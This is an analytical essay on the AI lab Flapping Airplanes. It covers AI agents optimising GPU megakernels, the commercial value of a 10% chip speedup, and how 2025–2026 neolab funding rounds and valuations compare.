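Together AI's 1,649 tokens a second is about 606 microseconds per token. Spector and colleagues had measured 600 microseconds for their megakernel on the same model and the same kind of chip, and had thanked Together AI for providing the chips. The agents therefore probably beat the Stanford megakernel or something very like it. If so, agents took about 18 months to overtake the work that made Ben Spector's reputation in this field. The agents reached about 71% of the theoretical limit, compared with 55% for the hand-written version.

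Together Compiler, the product built on this work, launched on 4 November. Cross (2026), in *GPU Kernel Optimization Gets 3.7x Boost via Together AI*, reports gains of up to 3.7 times on a chip from Nvidia's rival AMD. A gain that large probably reflects how little effort people had put into software for that chip. It still matters commercially, because agents can do the tedious work of adapting a model to each new chip, which a company like Flapping Airplanes might otherwise charge for.

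Barber describes tests in Together AI's technical paper in which human experts' advice on writing fast kernels made the company's agents do worse. Agents given a library of knowledge about optimisation achieved 25–31% less speedup in the same time. Starting them off with strategies written by experts worked less well than simply telling them to "make this forward pass as fast as possible". Custom tools for research and record-keeping also slowed them down.

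Cursor's experience was similar but less extreme. Stuart Sul, who led the work on Mixture-of-Kittens, co-authored all three Stanford projects. He and his colleagues write that AI now produces almost all of the simpler kernels that people used to write by hand. In 2025 a megakernel had needed a framework to hide some of the complexity, but in 2026 a very small team handled the complexity without one, with help from agents. KVM appears to be such a framework, and Sul, who helped build its predecessor, found that he no longer needed one.

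Still, Sul's team chose the design, deciding which GPU should fetch what, how much data to move at a time and when to reuse memory. The team writes that agents can produce excellent kernels when someone gives them the right directions. As of August, an expert who understood the whole system was still valuable on a hard new problem. Flapping Airplanes has such experts, and they can use the same agents as everyone else.

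Barber quotes the developers of TVM, an open-source compiler for AI models, who argue for a shared layer between agents and chips. An agent speeds up a kernel by repeatedly changing it, checking that the answer is still correct and measuring the speed. Each attempt takes time and money. If all agents use the same well-understood layer, they can share tools for checking and measuring instead of building new ones for each model. The TVM team suggests that compilers may eventually be more useful for understanding and verifying programs than for translating them.

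Checking is especially important for megakernels. Cohere warns that if one instruction updates a counter the wrong number of times, the whole program can freeze much later, in an unrelated place. Worse, a missing safeguard between processors can silently corrupt the results. The Stanford group said its megakernel for a 70-billion-parameter model was fragile. Cross says Together AI requires an engineer to approve every change its agents make before customers use it. Companies would pay for a runtime that reduced this work by making certain mistakes impossible.

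Together AI's own results suggest the opposite. The company found that agents did better with the model's source code than with a simplified description of it, because the description could not express some of the best optimisations. The agents spent about a fifth of their time reading files, but the freedom of working with the source code was worth it. A virtual machine with a fixed instruction set could also rule out some optimisations. Barber is reluctant to say which approach is better, because the best way to build these tools changes as the agents improve.

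The case for a shared runtime is stronger when several jobs run on one chip. An agent that rewrites one model's kernels makes that model faster but doesn't control what else the chip is doing. Something like an operating system has to decide which job gets which processors, memory and connections from moment to moment, and every job on the chip has to use the same one. A game of Doom is the only public evidence for this part of KVM, which its rivals don't offer.

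I think AI-written kernels have already taken away most of the advantage Flapping Airplanes could have had from being good at writing them. Any lasting advantage will have to come from packing different workloads together or from making new algorithms fast enough to test. AI agents make both easier for the lab and for its competitors, and a company such as Together AI already has customers whose workloads it could pack.

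### What 10% more from every chip is worth

Asher Spector told Bloomberg that getting 10% more performance out of each chip would be "tremendously economically valuable", Stanciuc reports. A chip that does 10% more work in an hour finishes the same job in 90.9% of the time (1 ÷ 1.1), so each unit of work costs about 9.1% less. For every $100 billion a year that AI companies spend on chips, they could save $9.1 billion and still get the same work done.

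If demand for chips exceeds supply, as Spector expects, the gain could be larger. Companies would use the extra capacity to serve customers they currently turn away, rather than buy fewer chips, and those customers could pay much more than the price of the chips. Better software also reduces the electricity and buildings needed for the same work.

A 10% gain seems realistic, since it is roughly what MPK gained over vLLM and SGLang on its larger models and much less than Cursor gained in training. But for some workloads, anyone can already get that 10% by installing a free compiler. Large AI companies have their own kernel engineers and probably start from something better than vLLM, so a further 10% would be harder to find there and worth more.

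Companies that sell software to speed up chips have particular difficulty keeping the value they create, because the customers that would save the most are also the best able to do the work themselves. At $3 per GPU per hour, a company with 20,000 GPUs spends about $526 million a year. A 10% speedup would save it $48 million, enough to pay for a good team of engineers and many agents. A company with 100 GPUs would save about $240,000, which is hardly worth the trouble of replacing the software its business runs on. The most promising customers are in between, with enough GPUs for the savings to matter but too few experts to do the work themselves.

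Customers will also compare KVM with the best free software available. Suppose KVM increases throughput by 10% and a free alternative increases it by 5%. A job that originally cost $100 would cost $95.24 with the free software and $90.91 with KVM. The customer would pay at most $4.33 for KVM, less than half of the full $9.09 saving, and would want to keep some of that $4.33 to make switching worthwhile.

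The next table applies this to $100 billion of yearly chip spending. The assumptions are invented, and each row adds one to those above it:

| Assumption | Value per year |
|---|---|
| Every chip does 10% more work | $9.1 billion |
| KVM runs on a tenth of the chips | $909 million |
| Free software would have delivered half of the 10% | $433 million |
| Flapping Airplanes charges a third of what customers save by choosing KVM | $144 million |

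The seller ends up with about 1.6% of the total value. Under more optimistic assumptions, where KVM ran on half of all chips and had no free competitor, the same one-third share would bring in $1.5 billion a year. Packing workloads together could also produce a gain much larger than 10%. But if free software caught up completely, the revenue would fall to zero, however valuable the extra performance was. Free kernel software has been improving quickly. The MPK team, Cursor and Cohere presented results between July and September 2026, and anyone can download the code for all three systems.

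Some of the value may also go to Nvidia. If software makes every H100 do 10% more work while chips are scarce, buyers will be willing to pay more for each one, and Nvidia can raise its prices. A software company can avoid this only if its software works equally well on other companies' chips, so that customers can buy those instead. Ben Spector's old research group has experience with AMD and Apple hardware, but everything Flapping Airplanes has said publicly about its own software concerns Nvidia's GPUs.

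The lab can keep the whole gain from the chips it uses itself. If it spends $900 million of the round on computing, a 10% improvement is equivalent to another $90 million of experiments. It can get this gain without winning customers or staying ahead of free software, as long as KVM works well enough for its own two dozen researchers.

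## What investors paid for other AI research labs in 2025 and 2026

Investors had bought stakes in many labs with no product to sell before they valued Flapping Airplanes at $6 billion. Those deals show whether the price was unusual, though not whether it was right.

Well-known researchers run most of the labs in the table below. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence (SSI), and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, started Thinking Machines Lab. David Silver of Ineffable Intelligence created AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. Jeff Dean left Google to start Discovery Loop. Humans& builds AI that works alongside people, Ricursive Intelligence uses AI to design chips, and Flourish studies the brain, hoping to make AI that needs much less electricity.

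| Lab | Date | Amount | Valuation | Age at the time | Product or revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | April 2025 | $2 billion | $32 billion | 10 months | None |
| Thinking Machines Lab | July 2025 | $2 billion | $12 billion post-money | 5 months | None |
| Humans& | January 2026 | $480 million | $4.48 billion | A few months | None |
| Ricursive Intelligence | January 2026 | $300 million | $4 billion | About 2 months after launch | None |
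| Flapping Airplanes (seed) | January 2026 | $180 million | $1.5 billion | 2 months | None |
| AMI | March 2026 | $1.03 billion | $4.53 billion post-money | Under a year | None |
| Ineffable Intelligence | April 2026 | $1.1 billion | $5.1 billion post-money | Under a year | None |
| Flourish | June 2026 | $500 million | $2.5 billion | Founded in 2025 | None |
| Mirendil | June 2026 | $200 million | Not given | Not given | None known |
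| Flapping Airplanes (Series A) | October 2026 | $1 billion | $6 billion | About 11 months | None |
| Discovery Loop | December 2026 | $1.2 billion | About $10 billion (talks only) | 4 months | None known |
| Thinking Machines Lab (talks only) | From September 2026 | $5–6 billion sought | At least $40 billion pre-money | 19 months | Tinker, a tool for customising models; over $100 million a year |

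Some of these figures are better sourced than others. Discovery Loop announced the size of its round, according to EconoTimes' *AI Startup Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* (2026), but the $10 billion valuation is what it was reportedly seeking in September. Bloomberg's *Murati’s Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025) relied on people familiar with the deal and gives a pre-money valuation. TechCrunch reported the Humans& and Ricursive rounds. The Flourish figures come from Wired, as cited in Deutscher's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026). Ineffable's valuation is the least well sourced because it comes from AgentScout's *Weekly Funding Roundup* (2026), an automated tracker that compiles other outlets' reports.

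The Flapping Airplanes round was ordinary in size. In *The Rise of the NeoLab*, Rosenberg and Kotite counted 13 AI model developers in North America and Europe that had raised at least $1 billion in one round between the start of 2025 and June 2026, and 8 of them were neolabs. Both authors are partners at Radical Ventures, which invests in many such labs and later co-led Discovery Loop's round. At this size, a round's name is a poor guide to how much was raised. Fortune (2025) asked whether a $2 billion round could still be a seed, and Thinking Machines went on to raise a seed round of that size, twice as large as Flapping Airplanes' Series A.

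Flapping Airplanes' round ranks third by valuation among the completed rounds, or fourth if Discovery Loop got the price it wanted. Comparing valuations without the new cash is fairer, because $1 billion in the bank is worth the same to any company. On that basis, investors valued AMI at $3.5 billion, Ineffable at $4 billion and Flapping Airplanes at $5 billion. The last figure assumes that its $6 billion valuation included the new money, which is the likelier reading. AMI's Yann LeCun has won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Ineffable's Silver had led one of the best-known projects in the history of AI, whereas the Spectors had recently been PhD students.

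Timing may be part of the explanation. Rosenberg and Kotite found that financing for neolabs was doubling every two quarters, and Flapping Airplanes raised its money about six months after Ineffable. This was also its second funding round, so investors could look at nine months of private work, while the others in that comparison were raising their first large rounds.

Flapping Airplanes' valuation rose fourfold in nine months, but SSI's had risen faster. According to press reports, SSI's valuation went from $5 billion in September 2024 to about $32 billion in April 2025, a 6.4-fold rise in seven months. If Thinking Machines completes its round at $40 billion pre-money, each share from its seed round will be worth 3.3 times as much as in July 2025. On the most likely figures, Flapping Airplanes' shares rose by the same multiple, but Thinking Machines took at least 14 months and had to build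 a business first.

### How many neolabs there are

Rosenberg and Kotite counted more than 40 neolabs, which had raised $40 billion in total by June 2026. The venture firm Leonis Capital found 119, which had raised $94.3 billion since 2024, according to 新浪科技's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026), a Chinese version of the firm's report published in September. *The Neolab Wild West*, by Joshi, Faulkner and colleagues (2026) for the venture firm NEA, lists 86.

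The dates explain only some of the difference. By Radical's figures, neolabs raised about $26 billion in the two quarters before its count. Even if they had raised that much again over the summer, the total would have been about $66 billion, well short of Leonis's. Most of the rest must come from definitions. Leonis includes robotics and AI for science, while Radical's own figure for neolabs that pursue general intelligence is only $15 billion, so the total can be six times larger depending on which companies are counted.

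NEA's list is broader in a different way, because it includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet's DeepMind, which doesn't sell its own shares. Joshi and colleagues put the combined valuation of AI research labs at $1.68 trillion, with 93.6% of it in general-purpose frontier labs, mainly OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and SSI. Specialist labs account for the remaining $108 billion or so. Radical's count of 40 labs and $40 billion is the most useful here because it excludes the largest labs and has a stated cut-off date.

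Even a careful count involves guesswork because these companies publish so little. Rosenberg and Kotite classify Flapping Airplanes as a developer of energy-based models, which score whole candidate answers against a set of constraints instead of producing one token at a time. The founders don't appear to have publicly described their work that way.

### What chance of success would justify $6 billion

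A small chance of a very large outcome can justify a high price. Suppose Flapping Airplanes will one day be worth either $100 billion or nothing. If the $6 billion valuation is post-money, the Series A investors bought a sixth of the company for $1 billion, and that stake would be worth $16.7 billion if the company succeeds. On average, they break even if the chance of success is 1 ÷ 16.7, or 6%.

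That leaves out dilution and time. Assume that later rounds shrink the investors' sixth to a tenth, so that their stake would be worth $10 billion. Assume also that success takes seven years, and that the investors could have earned 15% a year on other risky investments. Their $1 billion would have grown to

$1 billion × 1.15⁷ = $2.66 billion

They therefore need a 2.66 ÷ 10 = 27% chance of ending up with the $10 billion. Changing one assumption at a time shows how much each matters:

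| Assumptions | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|
| $100 billion outcome, no dilution, no discount for time | 6% |
| Dilution from a sixth to a tenth | 10% |
| Seven years at 15% a year, no dilution | 16% |
| Dilution and seven years | 27% |
| Dilution and ten years | 40% |
| Dilution and seven years, but a $1 trillion outcome | 2.7% |

All of these inputs are assumptions, and nobody has published the ones the investors used. Joshi and colleagues say a neolab's investors should expect to wait five to seven years for any commercial signal, and this calculation uses seven. Venture firms often want a return of 30% or more from a young company, but those targets already allow for the companies that fail. The calculation uses 15% to avoid counting the risk of failure twice. Using 30% would raise the required chance to 63%.

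The all-or-nothing assumption is too pessimistic, because a failed lab may still find a buyer. Suppose there is also a 40% chance that a larger company buys Flapping Airplanes after three years, for a price that returns exactly $1 billion to the Series A investors. Discounted at 15% a year, that possibility is worth $263 million today. The chance of the $100 billion outcome would then need to be only about 20%.

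A 20% chance is still high. Joshi and colleagues say the most highly valued tenth of software companies trade at about 15 to 18 times the next year's revenue. At 18 times, a $100 billion company would need $5.6 billion in revenue over the next year. If investors had paid for all 40 of Radical's neolabs on the terms of the 27% example, about 11 would have to become $100 billion companies for the investors to break even. Most of the 40 sold shares far more cheaply than Flapping Airplanes, so not all of them need odds that high.

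The price looks easier to defend in the trillion-dollar row, and OpenAI's valuation shows that a company can reach that value. But it is almost impossible to tell a 2.7% chance from a 1% chance, especially for a lab that hasn't published its results. If the true chance is 1%, the investors paid more than two and a half times what their shares were worth.

### What became of the earlier labs

Thinking Machines is the best-documented example of what happens after a round like this. Reuters' *A16z eyes leading mega round in former OpenAI CTO’s startup Thinking Machines* (2025) reported that it had no revenue or products in April 2025. That October it launched Tinker, which businesses use to customise AI models. Fortune (2026) names the hedge fund Bridgewater as a customer. In July 2026 the lab released its own model, Inkling, which anyone can use for free.

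Reports of Thinking Machines Lab's revenue differ. PYMNTS's *Thinking Machines Lab Seeks $1 Billion at $40 Billion Valuation* cites The Information's figure of at least a few hundred million dollars in annualized revenue. TechCrunch's source said more than $100 million, according to FutureSearch's *Forecasting Thinking Machines Lab's Revenue and $50B Round*. FutureSearch weighed both figures and estimated $125 million to $175 million for autumn 2026, when the lab's product was about a year old.

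Mira Murati's lab has been less successful at keeping its people. According to FutureSearch's timeline, three co-founders returned to OpenAI in January 2026 and a fourth, Lilian Weng, followed in July. Стаценко (2026) reports in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* that a third of the team had left by November, some of them for Meta.

In late 2025, Thinking Machines Lab was discussing a funding round at a valuation of at least $50 billion. The talks reportedly collapsed after the co-founders left, and the departures seem to be the reason. In September 2026 the lab was asking for less. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*, describes talks to raise $5 billion to $6 billion at a valuation of $40 billion or more before the new money. The information came from Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), an existing shareholder, which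 had been briefing its own backers. The lab was still preparing the round in November.

SSI, by contrast, has raised more money while showing outsiders almost nothing. FutureSearch puts its total funding at about $8 billion, and Rosenberg and Kotite note that it reached its $32 billion valuation without a public roadmap. Its lack of smaller products is consistent with its stated aim in 2024, "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence".

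The clearest sale was in May 2026, when the German software company SAP bought Prior Labs, which specializes in models for tabular data. None of the labs in the table appears to have shut down, but that is weak evidence that they are doing well, because most are less than two years old and have had little time to spend what they raised.

### The arguments over these prices

One argument for these high prices is that very few people can do this research. Leonis Capital compares pricing a neolab to an auction for people leaving the big companies, where founders, recruits and endorsements all add to the valuation. Radical Blog says investors increasingly see elite researchers as an asset class. On this view, the researchers protect investors from the worst losses, because a large company will want them even if the lab never sells anything.

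Flapping Airplanes' valuation comes to about $250 million per person, which is close to the going rate for AI research labs. Discovery Loop had a founding team of 43, so a $10 billion valuation would be about $233 million per person.

But investors own shares in the company, and its researchers can leave. OpenAI rehired four of Thinking Machines' founders, and a lab's shareholders get nothing when another company hires its staff. In Rosenberg and Kotite's worst case, researchers leave for companies offering ten times the pay, and nobody can use what they built. They also warn that most of the big cloud companies already have a partner lab, so there are fewer natural buyers each year. In some recent deals, the buyer has hired the team and paid the investors little or nothing.

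Joshi and colleagues are more optimistic about sales of AI labs. They cite SAP, which committed more than €1 billion to Prior Labs despite having its own AI team, as a sign that established companies will pay for abilities they can't build quickly enough. The deal is a useful example for a specialist lab, but a sale of Flapping Airplanes at that price would at best roughly return its investors' money. SAP's commitment may include future research spending as well as the purchase price.

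Supporters of these prices rely even more on the success of OpenAI and Anthropic. Rosenberg and Kotite call them "existence proofs" that a new team can reach the front of the field. Both companies now have revenues in the tens of billions of dollars a year, and their early investors have made very large returns. Leonis adds that a breakthrough in AI can bring in paying customers within months, while most deep technology takes many years to reach the market.

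The amounts raised make the precedent less encouraging. OpenAI and Anthropic together raised $5.3 billion in the seven years between OpenAI's founding and the release of ChatGPT. Rosenberg and Kotite calculate that neolabs raised about seven times that in the year to June 2026. Neolabs have to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic as well as with each other. FutureSearch, which has published forecasts for six neolabs, calls their chances of being competitive in the race to AGI "obviously low". It gives Thinking Machines a 6% chance of getting any model into the top ten of a widely used ranking before 2028.

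Investors have also become a little more careful with OpenAI. In the autumn of 2026 it sought $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, but by the end of October it had secured about $11 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to Ghosts in the Machine's *OpenAI Wanted $30BN. It Got $11BN* (2026). Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026) gives the same amount and valuation. OpenAI still shows how valuable a research lab can become, but the shortfall suggests that the biggest investors have limits, and young labs will need those investors for their later rounds.

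The simplest objection is that these companies have no product. Leonis contrasts them with biotechnology startups, which also spend years on research before they earn anything. A drug company must pass fixed tests (laboratory studies, three phases of clinical trials and a regulator's approval), and investors set a new price after each one. Neolabs have only occasional outside signals of progress. Flapping Airplanes' valuation quadrupled without any public result comparable to passing one of those tests.

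Thinking Machines is the best counterexample, because it had nothing to sell in April 2025 and a real business 17 months later. Even so, its revenue is far too low to justify its price by ordinary standards. A $40 billion valuation is about 270 times its revenue of $150 million a year, and would still be 111 times the $360 million that is FutureSearch's median forecast for the end of 2027. A lab can therefore have customers while most of its valuation still depends on a breakthrough that hasn't happened yet.

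Another worry is that the people setting the prices benefit when prices rise. Leonis found that strong demand for one round can become the reason for a higher price in the next. The investors also overlap. Sequoia backed both Ineffable and Flapping Airplanes, Kleiner Perkins backed Flapping Airplanes and Discovery Loop, and GV and Lux Capital both backed Flourish before October. Flourish's founder, Thomas Reardon, was a venture partner at Lux, according to Bloomberg's *Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation* (2026).

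Trades between existing shareholders and outside buyers give a partial check on these prices. FutureSearch reports that in August 2026, trades on Forge, a marketplace for shares in private companies, valued Thinking Machines at about $13.5 billion. Within weeks the lab was discussing a $40 billion valuation with its own investors. Such trades are often small, and the buyers may get ordinary shares and little inside information, which would explain some of the roughly threefold gap but probably not all of it.

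Rosenberg and Kotite give a reason for paying high prices that doesn't depend on marking up anyone's holdings. They expect most neolabs to fall short of the frontier, but think that one success could pay for an investor's whole portfolio. If so, missing the winner is a much worse mistake than overpaying for a lab. This argument is reasonable for a firm that can buy into many labs early. It works less well at a $6 billion valuation, where even a $100 billion success would return only ten times the investment after the dilution assumed earlier. A firm that split its money equally among a dozen such deals would lose money if one succeeded and the rest returned nothing.

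Chip makers' investments are also harder to interpret, because the companies they fund will spend the money on chips. Nvidia has invested in more AI model developers than any venture firm has, by Rosenberg and Kotite's count. In March 2026 Thinking Machines Lab (2026) announced an investment from Nvidia and a plan to install at least a gigawatt of Nvidia's systems. FutureSearch estimates that this much computing would cost roughly $50 billion. Nvidia would also supply about half of the round under discussion since September.

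A supplier in this position can afford to pay more for shares than an ordinary investor. Suppose Nvidia invests $3 billion, the lab spends all of it on Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia makes 70 cents of gross profit on each dollar of sales. Nvidia gets $2.1 billion back, so the shares effectively cost it $900 million. If Nvidia would have sold the same chips to other customers anyway, it gets no such discount. In either case, a valuation that Nvidia helped to set is weaker evidence of the lab's prospects than one set only by investors who have nothing to sell to the lab.

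Computing typically takes well over half of a neolab's spending. Rosenberg and Kotite think these deals help the labs because guaranteed access to chips for several years is now harder to get than money, and a lab that has it could overtake a richer one that doesn't. That may well be true of Thinking Machines, which trains large models. It matters less to Flapping Airplanes, since two venture firms led its round and the size of Nvidia's stake is unknown.

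The Bank of England warned in November 2026 that AI was adding to risks in the financial system. It was mainly concerned about borrowing, whereas Flapping Airplanes sold shares. If the lab fails, its investors will bear the loss. Lenders would be exposed only if the lab had also borrowed, or if a cloud company had borrowed to buy chips because the lab had promised to rent them.
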